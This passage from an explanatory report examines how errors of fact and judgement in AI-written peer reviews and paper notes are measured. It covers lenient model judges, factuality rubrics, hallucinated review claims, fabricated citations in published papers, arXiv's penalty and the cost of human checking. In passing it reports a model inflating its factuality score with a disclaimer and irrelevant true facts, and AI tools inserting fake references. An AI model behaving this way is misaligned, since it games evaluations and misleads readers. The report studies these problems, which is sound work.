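The scientists marked most criticisms correct, so two of them would often agree by chance. They also chose between two answers on correctness but three on significance, which lowers raw agreement on significance. For the AI reviewers' criticisms, both coefficients are higher for correctness, as expected if correctness is closer to a matter of fact. For the human reviewers' criticisms, however, kappa is higher for significance.

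The scientists also often disagreed about which points were "incorrect". If both scientists in a pair used the label equally often, then when one applied it to an AI reviewer's point, the other did too about half the time, compared with about a fifth of the time for human reviewers' points. The gap in correctness between the AI reviewers and the best human reviewers can still be real, because it averages over hundreds of ratings, but a single "incorrect" label is less reliable than a failed check against a record.

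Part of the reason is that a criticism usually combines a fact with a judgement. In a particle physics paper from CERN, GPT-5.2 complained that the authors hadn't documented their analysis well enough for outsiders to reproduce it. The scientist who rated this comment agreed that the details were missing but called it irrelevant, because physicists there keep such details within the collaboration. GPT-5.2 had misjudged what the field expects. In a paper on air quality in China, Claude Opus 4.5 made a factual error that anyone with the paper could confirm. It said that the authors had ignored a known bias in climate models, but they had corrected for it with a calibration procedure, which the scientist rating the comment cited by line number.

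The scientists' written comments suggest that misjudged severity was the more common problem. Of 260 comments on the AI reviewers' weaknesses, 54 were about ignoring the norms of a field and 46 about excessive demands, while 37 were about claiming that something was missing when the paper contained it. Comments were optional, so these counts don't give error rates. The scientists praised the AI reviewers most often for checking statistics and methods (45 comments) and for reading the authors' code (28), which one scientist admitted not doing regularly because it takes so long.

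### Three AI reviewers are not three opinions

Kim and colleagues also measured how often two reviewers made the same criticism. They paired every criticism from one reviewer with every criticism from another reviewer of the same paper, then used GPT-5.4 to check whether the two criticisms made the same complaint about the same part of the paper.

In a test on 164 pairs, GPT-5.4 recognised 87.1% of the matches and wrongly reported a match for 3.2% of the other pairs. If the true share of matches is m, the share it reports, p, should therefore be 0.871m + 0.032(1 − m), which gives

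m = (p − 0.032) / 0.839

This correction lowers the figure for two human reviewers from 6.0% to 3.4% and leaves the figure for two different AI reviewers at about 21%, roughly six times as high.

Some of that difference comes from the length of the reviews. Suppose two reviewers each repeat half of the other's points. If they make four points each, 2 of the 16 possible pairs of points match, or 12.5%. If they make eight each, 4 of the 64 match, or 6.25%. The human reviews averaged 8.8 points and the AI reviews 4.2, so length accounts for about a factor of two. Identical instructions to pick the most serious problems probably account for some of the rest. The human figure is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 7.7%.

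AI reviewers repeated one another much more than they repeated people. One AI reviewer raised 27% of a human reviewer's points, and another human raised 26%. Three AI reviewers together raised 46%. A single AI reviewer therefore adds about as much variety as another person would, but a second and third add less. An objection made by three models has weaker support than one made independently by three people.

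About a quarter of the AI reviewers' points were not raised by any human. Of these, 82% were correct, close to the 84% for points that a human had also raised. Scoring a model by its overlap with human reviews would count all of the extra points as errors.

### When a model rates the criticisms

Expert ratings are too expensive to repeat for every new model, so Kim and colleagues built PeerReview Bench, which replaces the scientists with a model judge. Precision is the share of an AI reviewer's criticisms that the judge rates fully positive. Recall is the share of the human reviewers' fully positive criticisms that the AI reviewer also raises. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best combined score (an F1 of 50.9) among the twelve models tested under the five-point limit. GPT-5.4 had a precision of 93.8% but a recall of 26.6%.

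Model judges agreed with the scientists about as often as the scientists agreed with one another. Claude Opus 4.7, for instance, matched them on 87.9% of the ratings for correctness and 56.7% of those for significance. Yet the benchmark gives two of the three original AI reviewers much higher marks than the scientists did:

| AI reviewer | Fully positive, according to scientists | Fully positive, according to the model judge |
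|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 60.0% | 88.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 53.1% | 75.5% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 50.2% | 53.4% |

The benchmark uses 78 of the papers and a slightly newer version of the reviewing software, but these differences seem unlikely to explain a gap of 29 points. A more likely reason is that agreement doesn't measure bias. When two raters agree on only about 57% of significance ratings, one can be consistently more generous than the other even if they agree as often as two people would. Kim and colleagues report that the judge is too lenient towards technically detailed criticisms, and AI reviewers write a lot of those.

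The judge's leniency also makes it hard to tell whether the five-point limit made the AI reviewers look better than they are. When Kim and colleagues raised the limit to 15 for GPT-5.4, the model made about twice as many criticisms, its recall rose to 42.3%, and its precision did not fall. This suggests the model had more good points to make, but the lenient judge might have missed a drop in precision that scientists would have noticed.

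### A serious objection and an important paper

Readers of the AAAI-26 reviews complained that the reviews judged significance poorly, while the scientists in Kim and colleagues' study found the AI reviewers' points more significant than those of the best human. "Significance" means the importance of a paper in the first study and the importance of a criticism in the second.

A language model can often recognise a serious criticism by following the paper's argument. For the invented paper, the methods section and the code would probably show whether the authors had tested their model on its training records. Judging whether the paper is an important advance takes knowledge of the field, most of which is outside the paper.

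The studies agree that weak knowledge of the field was a main complaint. Ignorance of a field's norms was the scientists' most common complaint, and shallow knowledge of the field was among the main complaints about the AAAI-26 reviews. The studies seem to disagree about minor issues, which the AAAI-26 reviews overemphasised. But that system wrote long reviews with a detailed list of weaknesses, whereas Kim and colleagues allowed five points. The papers, readers and models also differed, so neither the limit nor any other single difference can fully explain the disagreement.

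Neither study gives comparable error rates for facts and judgements. The AAAI-26 pilot measured the rate of false details in citations and the rate at which planted flaws were missed, but collected only opinions about everything else. Kim and colleagues rated the correctness and significance of the same criticisms, but "correct" included some judgement, and they did not report separate results for the AI reviewers' criticisms of novelty. UT Austin's *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Peer Reviews at EMNLP 2026*, a follow-up at a conference on language processing, compares the factual accuracy of AI reviews as well as their usefulness, so it may help establish an error rate for facts. An error rate for judgements would require systems that give an answer on claim 6. The AAAI-26 system gave no scores, and the AI reviewers in Kim and colleagues' study wrote only criticisms, so neither had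 to say how important a paper was.

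## Rubrics that score facts and judgements separately

To measure errors of fact and errors of judgement in the same text, raters have to sort its claims before they score them. A rubric for this usually has some version of five steps:

1. Split the text into single claims.
2. Decide whether each claim is checkable.
3. Choose the evidence.
4. Label each checkable claim against that evidence.
5. Report separate results for facts, omissions and judgements.

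Researchers have mostly tested facts and left out judgements. Their tests still help with scoring notes on papers, because they show how much the choices at each step can change a score.

### From FActScore to VeriScore

Sewon Min and colleagues published FActScore in 2023 to measure the accuracy of model-written biographies. It breaks a biography into atomic facts, which are statements with one piece of information each, and reports the share that Wikipedia supports. If a biography gets a chemist's birthplace right but the birth year wrong, the birthplace still counts as correct.

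FActScore treats every statement as checkable, which causes problems in texts that contain advice or opinions. VeriScore, which Yixiao Song and colleagues published in 2024, extracts only verifiable claims. It uses the neighbouring sentences to determine what each claim refers to, then compares the claim with web search results. VeriScore should exclude a sentence such as "It is an important advance" before checking.

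Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, audited VeriScore's labels. Two of the researchers labelled the same 300 claims without seeing the automatic verdicts, and both judged that 24 were not claims. Splitting text into claims is not purely mechanical. VeriScore had extracted bare song titles from one biography, and in another it counted "was a community leader" and "was an community leader" as two supported claims. When it processed the same answers twice, it produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers.

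Where the two researchers agreed about a claim, VeriScore was right on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. If it accepts 40 of 100 claims, these rates imply that about 39 of the accepted claims and 21 of the rejected ones have support, so the true share of supported claims is about 60%. This correction is rough because the two rates cover only the 78% of claims on which the researchers agreed.

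The choice of evidence can matter even more. If the search finds nothing to support a true claim, VeriScore gives it the same label as a false one. When Amatya and colleagues checked the same biographies from one model against Wikipedia articles instead of web search results, the average share of supported claims fell from 35% to 14%.

A high share of supported claims doesn't make an answer useful, either. The model with the highest share on biographies gave one-sentence answers that averaged 0.4 supported claims each. Nearly all the claims in another model's answer about a garden designer called Diego Suarez were supported, but the answer began with a disclaimer that the model had no information about him and then described what garden designers do.

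VeriScore measures recall by comparing the number of supported claims with a target, such as the median number of claims in the answers tested. A model can reach the target with irrelevant facts, and its score also depends on which target is chosen. A rubric for notes on papers can instead list the items that every note should contain.

### Deciding what is checkable

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) counted the uncheckable claims instead of discarding them at the start. They collected 1,913 claims from eleven models' answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. Three annotators compared each claim with pages from an approved list of websites, which cost about $7.50 per claim.

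| Label | Meaning | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The evidence shows that the claim is correct | 929 (48.6%) |
| Refuted | The evidence shows that the claim is incorrect | 250 (13.1%) |
| Not enough information | The claim states a fact, but the evidence doesn't settle it | 559 (29.2%) |
| Unevaluable | Nobody could verify the claim, even in principle | 175 (9.1%) |

More evidence could settle a claim labelled "not enough information", but not one labelled "unevaluable". Unevaluable claims include recommendations, hypothetical statements, remarks by a model about itself ("I cannot provide detailed information"), and vague comparisons ("The government allocates a large budget to scholarships"). The claim about scholarships becomes checkable if the model gives the amount. In a note on a paper, "a large improvement" could similarly become "an improvement of three percentage points over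 the best earlier method".

The 9.1% is probably an underestimate. Before the annotators saw the claims, a language model had revised them to make them easier to verify. The researchers also kept the "unevaluable" label only when all three annotators had chosen it.

The share of claims refuted also depends on the denominator. The 250 refuted claims are 13% of all claims, 14% of those that someone could in principle check, and 21% of those that the evidence settled.

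One of the rules would be risky for claim 5, that the invented paper is the first to test its method on clinical text. Under that rule, annotators mark a claim that something has not happened as "supported" if none of the pages mentions it happening. This is reasonable for a claim that Japan's weather agency has not made a particular announcement, since an official announcement would be easy to find. An obscure earlier paper is much easier to miss, so a rubric for notes should have annotators label a claim like claim 5 "not enough information" and record their search.

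The label can also depend on what else is in the checker's input. When Niwa and colleagues gave a small open model the whole answer along with the claim and the evidence, the share of claims it labelled as supported rose from 54% to 93%, even though the instructions told it to judge only the claim. The two commercial models in the study, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, were much less sensitive to the added text, but giving a model judge one claim at a time is still safer.

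People don't fully agree on what counts as opinion. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026) had 24 linguistics students label each sentence in transcripts of TED talks as evaluative or not. The students also labelled whether each evaluative sentence expressed an emotion, judged someone's behaviour or assessed a thing. Even after a semester of training, they did not reach high agreement. The researchers had them label whole sentences because annotators struggled to mark where an evaluative expression started and ended.

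Imamovic and colleagues also cite Read and Carroll's earlier study of book reviews, in which two annotators did mark the expressions themselves. Their agreement was 0.698 on the F-score, so if each had marked 100 expressions, about 70 would have matched. Agreement on the three kinds of evaluation was between 0.52 and 0.59.

Notes on papers should be easier to sort, since raters only need to separate facts from judgements, and the students in the TED study were not native speakers of English. But some claims will still be hard to classify. In "The method clearly outperforms earlier work", anyone can check the comparison in a results table, but "clearly" depends on the reader's standards. Before anyone scores the claims, two people should sort them independently and report how often they agreed.

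### Factual errors in peer reviews

Peer reviews mix facts and opinions more than most texts. To deal with this, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *HalluPeer*, narrowly define a hallucination as a claim in a review that the paper under review contradicts or doesn't support. Unfair opinions about novelty don't count, so a review could misjudge claims 5 and 6 badly and still have no hallucinations.

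Lin and colleagues had a language model plant errors in human-written reviews of 12,000 papers from two AI conferences. They tested whether other systems could tell which reviews contained a planted error. Four general fact-checking programs were right 51% or 52% of the time, close to chance. Language models given only a prompt were right 56% to 63% of the time, and a model trained on the planted errors was right 90% of the time.

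Splitting the reviews into sentences made the task easier for the prompted models. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, GPT-5.2 scored 0.21 on whole reviews and 0.56 on single sentences.

The systems also had to name the type of error in a sentence. The table gives the best F1 scores for four of the nine types.

| Type of error | Best prompted model | Best trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 0.73 | 0.91 |
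| Wrong name or term | 0.41 | 0.84 |
| Claim too general | 0.26 | 0.89 |
| Exaggeration | 0.15 | 0.89 |

A wrong number is easy to classify. Identifying exaggeration is closer to a judgement, because someone has to decide how strong a statement the evidence justifies. However, a low score on exaggeration doesn't necessarily mean that the model missed the error, since it may have noticed the sentence but labelled it too general. The large gains from training suggest that part of the difficulty was learning how the researchers distinguished the error types.

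Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones, so Lin and colleagues also used 1,161 real reviews from NeurIPS 2024. Two experts compared these with the papers and found 20 reviews that contained a hallucination.

| | Trained detector | Claude Opus 4.7 with a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews with a hallucination, flagged | 20 | 17 |
| Reviews with a hallucination, missed | 0 | 3 |
| Other reviews, flagged | 252 | 3 |
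| Other reviews, not flagged | 889 | 1,138 |

The trained detector flagged all 20 reviews that contained a hallucination, but it also flagged 252 of the 1,141 that didn't, a false-positive rate of 22.1%. Only 20 of the 272 reviews it flagged, or 7.4%, therefore contained one. The share is so low because hallucinations were rare. If half of the reviews had contained one, 82% of the same detector's flags would have been correct.

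A separate check of the detector gave a similar result. Experts examined 200 of its alarms from a larger set of NeurIPS reviews and confirmed 11. In one confirmed case, a reviewer asked why the threshold was 0.5, when the paper gives 0.2. Some of the false alarms were for reviews that accurately repeated an exaggerated claim from the paper.

Of Claude's 20 alarms, 17 were correct, a far higher share than the trained detector's. Claude missed three hallucinations that the detector found, but 20 hallucinations are too few to establish which system misses more. The detector found all 20, which is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 83%.

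### Recording the kind of error

A label such as "refuted" doesn't show what went wrong. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) provides a more detailed list, developed with three scientists who assessed a model's answers to questions about their own papers. From 68 questions and answers, the team identified 20 error patterns in seven categories, including fabricated citations, invented technical terms and failures to combine information from several papers.

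The list also covers omissions. One question was how engineers had tested a set of microphones before using it. The model's answer was accurate but left out the main test. A model developer labelled the answer as lacking crucial detail. A scientist who knew the project also saw that it misrepresented the order of the tests.

Ten more scientists then tried the list. They readily noticed incorrect and incomplete answers without it, but it seemed to help them find subtle hallucinations and citation errors they had overlooked. The evidence comes from observation and interviews, not error rates, but it is a good reason to give even experts a checklist.

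In *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation*, Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2026) scored accuracy separately from writing quality. They gave AI agents a short summary of each of 51 published papers, along with its figures, tables and references, and had them write the full paper. A language model scored how well the result covered the original's key points. It also labelled each claim as supported by the original, neutral (absent from it but reasonable) or contradictory, and each contradiction as major or minor. A second model rechecked the contradictions.

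| Agent | Coverage of key points (1 to 5) | Major contradictions per paper |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.86 | 10.4 |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 3.59 | 3.0 |

Claude Code covered the papers better but made over three times as many serious errors. Length could explain part of that gap, because these are counts and not rates. When the researchers checked 97 of the major contradictions by hand, 96% were real. They did not measure how many contradictions the method missed. Both models are now old, but the scoring method can be used with other models.

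SciHal, a 2025 competition to detect hallucinations in answers from AI research assistants, used the similar labels "entailment", "contradiction" and "unverifiable". "Unverifiable" is a better name than "neutral" for a claim that the source doesn't mention, because the claim may well be false.

The next table applies the definitions of four of these schemes to statements about the invented paper. The paper gives an accuracy of 71.4% and doesn't mention where Okafor and Lind collected their records.

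| Statement | VeriScore | Niwa and colleagues | Lin and colleagues | Miyai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Accuracy was 74.1%" | Not supported | Refuted | Hallucination | Major contradiction |
| "Okafor and Lind collected their records in two hospitals" (true) | Supported, if the search finds it | Supported, if an approved site confirms it | Hallucination | Neutral |
| "It is an important advance" | Left out | Unevaluable | Outside the definition | Left out |

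All four schemes catch the wrong number but don't score the judgement. They differ most on the true statement that the paper doesn't contain, so two of them could give quite different hallucination rates for the same note.

### Scoring the six claims

A full score for the six-claim note starts with splitting it. Claim 1 contains two facts, that the cited work exists and that the data came from it. Claim 2 also contains two, the accuracy and the number of test items. Claim 5 splits into a checkable part and a judgement. Suppose the raters then find the following:

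| Claim | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. Okafor and Lind (2024) exists | Library catalogue | Right |
| 1b. The dataset comes from it | Methods section | Right |
| 2a. The system's accuracy was 71.4% | Results table | Right |
| 2b. The authors calculated it on 1,200 test items | Methods section | Wrong (the whole test set has 1,200 items, but they used only part of it) |
| 3. The paper's code is at this address | The paper and the repository | Right |
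| 4. The method is a retrieval method | Methods section and a written rule for the label | Right |
| 5a. No earlier paper tested such a method on doctors' notes | Search of two databases | Not settled (the search found none) |
| 5b. Earlier work on X-ray reports is different enough for this paper to count as first | Five specialists | Three agree |
| 6. The paper is an important advance | Five specialists | One agrees |

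**Facts.** Of the seven factual claims, five are right, one is wrong and the evidence doesn't settle the other. The error rate is one in six, or 17%, because it excludes the unsettled claim. The percentage should be published with the number of unsettled claims, because a rater can lower the rate by refusing to settle difficult ones.

**Omissions.** Suppose the template asks for seven items: the data source, the accuracy, the number of test items, the code address, the type of method, the best earlier result on the same test and the main limitation. The note lacks the last two, so its omission rate is 2/7, or 29%. The wrong number of test items counts only as an error, since counting it as an omission too would penalise one mistake twice.

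For judgements, the raters report how often the note agrees with the specialists and how often the specialists agree with one another. On claim 6, one of the five specialists calls the paper important and the other four do not, so six of the ten pairs of specialists agree.

| Judgement | Note agrees with a specialist | Two specialists agree |
|---|---|---|
| 5b. Different enough to count as first | 3 of 5 (60%) | 4 of 10 pairs (40%) |
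| 6. An important advance | 1 of 5 (20%) | 6 of 10 pairs (60%) |

On claim 5b, the specialists are so divided that the note could hardly be called wrong. On claim 6, the note's verdict matches theirs much less often than their verdicts match one another, which is some evidence of poor judgement, but one paper is far too little to establish that. With 100 papers, the raters could compare the same two percentages, and add kappa and the full table of answers to check whether the model gives the same verdict every time.

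The specialists should answer before they see the note, so that it doesn't influence them. They also need the results for the facts before they answer. If a better search found an earlier test on doctors' notes, claim 5a would be wrong and nobody would need to answer 5b. Kim and colleagues similarly had scientists rate the significance of a criticism only if it was correct.

### What a single score hides

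A rubric should report these results separately, rather than treat the specialists' majority opinion as the correct answer and count all the claims together. Suppose two models each write 100 notes like this one, and the evidence settles every factual claim.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Facts right, of 700 | 665 (95%) | 595 (85%) |
| Judgements that match the majority, of 200 | 100 (50%) | 170 (85%) |
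| Merged score, of 900 | 765 (85%) | 765 (85%) |

The merged scores are identical, but model B makes three times as many factual errors, and model A's judgements match the majority no more often than a coin toss would. Model A is the better choice for filling a database with accuracy figures and code links. Someone who wants help deciding which papers to read might prefer model B, as long as they check the facts.

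The merged score also depends on how finely the raters split the text. Suppose they split every factual claim in two, and both halves are right or wrong together. There are now 1,400 facts and still 200 judgements. Model A's merged score rises to 1,430 out of 1,600, or 89%, while model B's stays at 85%. Model A now appears better, although both models' annotations are the same as before.

A merged score also counts ordinary disagreement as error. If a typical specialist matches the majority of the others on 75% of the judgements, a specialist who got every fact right would score 850 out of 900, or 94%. The missing 6% would look like mistakes, and a model could gain those points by learning to predict the majority.

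Even a score for facts alone can hide errors on the most important claims. Niwa and colleagues also labelled each claim by whether it directly answered the question or only added related information. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest overall accuracy of the six models at checking claims, at 74.6%. On claims that directly answered the question, it scored 67.0%, while the three models closest to it overall scored between 69.7% and 71.0%. The overall figure hid this weakness because there were about two and a half times as many supplementary claims. Similarly, a wrong accuracy figure in a note on a paper could have little effect on the score if the page numbers and coauthors' names are correct, so the main result should be scored separately.

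## Deciding which outputs a person must approve

A model's error rate is only one factor in deciding which of its claims a person should approve before anyone uses them. The decision also depends on how much harm an error would do, how likely a person is to notice it, and how much work the check takes.

### When a check is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that a claim is wrong, L the harm if the error stands, d the chance that a person who checks the claim catches and corrects the error, and c the cost of the check. If nobody checks, the expected harm is pL. If somebody does, the expected total is c + p(1 − d)L, the cost of the check plus the harm from errors that the person misses. Checking is therefore worthwhile when

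p × d × L > c

A study by Niwa and colleagues gives a guide to c, the cost of a check. Three annotators each spent about three minutes on a claim, at $2.50 per annotator or $7.50 per claim, which is roughly $50 an hour for each annotator. Software had already collected up to ten web pages for each claim, so a check that needs a long search or a specialist will cost more.

In the table, $7.50 pays for nine minutes of one person's time, and the $100 for claim 5 pays for two hours of searching and reading. The values of p, d and L are invented.

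| Claim and use | p | d | L | p × d × L | c | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (data source), written from memory | 0.30 | 0.9 | $40 | $10.80 | $7.50 | Yes |
| 1, after a database lookup | 0.03 | 0.9 | $40 | $1.08 | $7.50 | No |
| 2 (accuracy), in a database for browsing | 0.05 | 0.8 | $50 | $2.00 | $7.50 | No |
| 2, in an analysis that guides hospital purchases | 0.05 | 0.8 | $5,000 | $200 | $7.50 | Yes |
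| 5 (first on clinical text), in a reading list | 0.25 | 0.5 | $100 | $12.50 | $100 | No |
| 5, in a grant application | 0.25 | 0.5 | $2,000 | $250 | $100 | Yes |

Claim 1 has the highest error rate when the model writes it from memory, but a database lookup costs almost nothing and removes most of the errors. Most of the remaining errors are citations of real papers that aren't the source of the data. Claim 2 has a much lower error rate, but a person should check it if a hospital might buy the wrong system because of an error. With these values of p and d, the check is worth its cost once the harm from an error exceeds $7.50/0.04, or about $190.

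For claim 5, d is only 0.5 because a second search can miss the same earlier paper as the first. When a check catches only half the errors, an error must do twice as much harm to justify the check as when it catches them all.

### Approving a judgement

The rule assumes that a check never makes a claim worse. That is nearly true for facts, since the checker can point to a record. But a specialist who reviews claim 6, that the paper is an important advance, might replace a verdict that most specialists share with one that they reject. If f is the chance that a check turns a right claim into a wrong one, the condition becomes

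(p × d − (1 − p) × f) × L > c

For claim 6, "right" can only mean something like "what most of a large panel of specialists would say". Suppose the model matches the panel on 60% of papers, and a single specialist matches it on 65%, both where the model matches the panel and where it doesn't. If the specialist's verdict always replaces the model's, then p is 0.4, d is 0.65 and f is 0.35. The benefit is (0.26 − 0.21) × L, or 0.05L. Under the simpler rule, it would be 0.26L, about five times as much.

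An hour of the specialist's time costs $50, so the check is worthwhile only if a wrong verdict would cost more than $1,000. Three specialists who vote independently would match the panel about 72% of the time. If a wrong verdict costs $2,000, using one specialist gives a net benefit of $50, and using three gives about $86.

Approval therefore can't confirm claim 6 the way it can confirm claim 2. It adds a second opinion and someone accountable for the verdict. This is useful because authors can ask a named specialist for reasons and argue with them. But a note that calls claim 6 "approved" could lead readers to think somebody has verified it. "One specialist in medical retrieval agrees" would be more accurate.

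### Two audits of published references

References are the easiest part of a paper to check, but fabricated ones get published when nobody checks them. *Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and Gupta, 2026), a letter in the medical journal *The Lancet*, describes an audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers in PubMed Central, a free archive of full-text articles. Of the papers' 125.6 million references, 97.1 million had an identifier from PubMed, the main index of biomedical research. Software compared each of these references with the record for its identifier. Filters, including a language model, set aside mismatches that were only differences in formatting, and the software searched four databases for the remaining titles. A reference counted as fabricated if its title was in none of them.

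The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023 about one paper in 2,828 had at least one. By 2025 it was one paper in 458, and during the first seven weeks of 2026 it was one in 277. Three reviewers checked 500 entries and put the system's precision at 91%, so about 360 of the 4,046 may be false alarms. Nobody measured how many fabricated references the system missed.

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references. They searched for each title in two large databases, used a language model to remove items that weren't academic references, and looked up the rest in Google Scholar. Some real references always fail such a search, so the researchers measured how far the share of unmatched references had risen above its level before language models were in wide use. They didn't label individual references as fabricated.

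| | Topaz and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | PubMed Central's open-access subset, January 2023 to February 2026 | Three preprint servers and a 10% sample of PubMed Central, from 2020 to 2025 |
| References checked | 97.1 million | 111 million |
| What the count measures | Individual references with a title in none of four databases | Unmatched references above the earlier level |
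| Result | 4,046 over the whole period | 146,932 in 2025 alone |

The preprint servers explain only part of the gap between the two audits. Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 hallucinated references in PubMed Central alone in August 2025, twice as many as Topaz and colleagues found in more than three years. At about 51 references per paper, Zhao and colleagues' rate of 0.27% implies almost 1,400 hallucinated references per 10,000 papers. Topaz and colleagues found 51 per 10,000 in the last quarter of 2025.

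The *Lancet* figure is most likely lower because Topaz and colleagues checked only references with a PubMed identifier, excluding the other 23%. A paper that doesn't exist has no identifier of its own, so the audit could catch an invented reference only if it carried another paper's. They describe the excluded references as mostly websites, books and reports, but invented papers would be there too. The audit also discarded doubtful cases, whereas the statistical method counts any rise in unmatched titles, even if language models didn't cause it. The larger figure is probably closer to the true scale, though the *Lancet* figure is better evidence about particular papers. *Nature* has separately reported that tens of thousands of publications from 2025 might contain invalid references, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says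 analysis* (2026).

Neither audit proves that language models wrote the references. Topaz and colleagues also mention "paper mills", businesses that sell fraudulent papers. But Zhao and colleagues found more unmatched references in papers whose wording suggested AI use.

### Errors that reviewers pass

Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 preprints with unmatched references to their published versions, and estimate that 85.3% of the hallucinated references survived editing and peer review. In the terms of the rule, editing and peer review had a d of about 0.15 for this kind of error. Reviewers may be able to look up a title, but journals seldom ask them to look up every one.

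In controlled trials, reviewers found only a quarter to a third of the errors that researchers had planted in manuscripts, and training them helped little, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026).

Fabricated references are also spread thinly across papers, which makes spot checks inefficient. In the *Lancet* audit, 2,564 of the 2,810 affected papers had only one or two fabricated references, according to figures in CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026). If one of a paper's 50 references is fabricated, a reviewer who looks up five at random has a 10% chance of finding it, whereas software can look up all 50.

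Errors become harder to catch after publication. At the time of the audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations*. Other authors then copy the references. Google Scholar creates entries for works it has found only in other papers' reference lists, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of such entries for works that don't seem to exist. A lookup should require a record from a publisher or library. Otherwise, a fabricated title that several papers cite can pass as real.

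### arXiv's one-year ban

In May 2026 arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before peer review, announced a one-year ban for authors who don't check a model's output. According to 404 Media, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, wrote that if a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that its authors didn't check, "we can't trust anything in the paper". Such evidence includes hallucinated references and leftover remarks from the model, such as an offer to make changes. After the ban, a reputable peer-reviewed venue has to accept an author's papers before arXiv will post them.

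In July arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, described a slightly milder policy to CERN Courier (2026). arXiv will require peer-reviewed work in some cases, depending on the reason for the suspension, and will typically drop the requirement after three such papers. It usually holds all coauthors responsible, but it would let a collaboration of thousands identify the member at fault. According to TechSpot, moderators must verify the evidence before arXiv imposes a penalty, and authors can appeal.

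The ban changes L for the author. An invented reference mainly harms readers, so an author who considers only the harm to themselves may not bother to check. The threat of losing a year of arXiv submissions gives that author a reason to spend a few minutes with a citation checker. The effect depends on how often arXiv catches offenders, and research integrity experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) doubt that it can police the rule at scale. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of non-existent references were getting past arXiv's moderators before the ban, though moderators don't systematically check reference lists.

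Dietterich reasons that one invented reference casts doubt on everything else in the paper. It is a warning sign, but careful authors can miss one too. In CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*, Topaz said that an AI tool had inserted a fake citation while polishing one of Topaz's own papers. The citation got through several rounds of peer review before an editor noticed it.

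A penalty like this works only for facts. A moderator can show that a reference doesn't exist, but could hardly prove that nobody had thought about whether a paper was important.

### People checking extracted data

The best evidence on human approval comes from systematic reviews, which combine the results of many studies and need the same details from each. *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) compared two methods of extracting those details within six ongoing reviews. In one, a version of Claude extracted the data and a person verified it, while in the other, people did all the work. The comparison covered 9,341 data items from 63 studies, and the people judging the results didn't know which method had produced them.

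| | Claude with a human check | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect items | 9.0% | 11.0% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Sensitivity (share of the available data extracted) | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Positive predictive value (share of extracted data that was right) | 99.2% | 98.9% |

The AI-assisted method was slightly more accurate and saved a median of 41 minutes per study, worth about $34 at the rate used above. The difference in major errors is too small to mean much. The comparison can't show how many of Claude's errors the checkers caught, because Claude never worked alone. These versions of Claude are old, and a current model would probably make fewer errors.

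With either method, almost everything in the record was right, and most errors were missing items. *Will generative AI help solve systematic literature reviews?* reports a similar pattern for AI extraction across a two-year research programme, with a median accuracy of 100% and a median completeness of 92%. It also found that completeness was lower for studies with non-significant findings. Leaving out results that show no effect can be harmful because it makes a treatment look better than it is. To catch these omissions, a checker has to read the paper's results first and list what the record should contain.

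Most of the remaining cost is for human time. In *Evaluating the Performance of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Data Extraction Automation*, the model took 4.5 minutes per article alone and 64.5 minutes with human verification, compared with about 240 minutes for people working without it. The hour of checking would cost about $50. *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction* reports a smaller task that took 27 seconds without human review and just under 14 minutes with it. As models get faster and cheaper, human checking will make up nearly all of the cost, so choosing what to check will matter more.

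### Over-reliance

A person who sees the model's answer first may stop looking for mistakes. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research on this problem, called automation bias, and distinguishes following wrong advice from missing a problem that the system didn't flag. Someone checking claim 2 might accept 71.4% because it is in the table, without reading the row heading. They might also miss that the note omits the paper's main limitation. In the trial by Gartlehner and colleagues, omissions were also the most common error when people worked without AI, so over-reliance can't be the only cause.

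Asking a model to explain its answers doesn't necessarily help. *Trusting the Tool* summarises research in which explanations sometimes increased over-reliance, but reduced it when they made checking the answer easier than doing the task alone. For claim 2, the model can show the table with the relevant cell highlighted, and a checker can compare the headings in seconds. An explanation of claim 6 is a longer argument for the same opinion, which may persuade the specialist without making the verdict easier to check.

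People also rely less on a model if they have to decide before they see its answer. In a 2026 review of teacher coaching, *Teacher Coaching and Consultation with Active Components*, two people independently reassessed every decision a model had made about which studies to include, without seeing its answer where the workflow allowed. *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (2026) reversed the usual order by having people extract the data and GPT-4 check it. A person then settled the disagreements.

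Having the checker decide before seeing the model's answer gives up most of the time savings, since the checker does the whole task. It makes more sense for judgements than for facts, because seeing the model's answer might change a specialist's opinion of a paper but can't change a number in a table.

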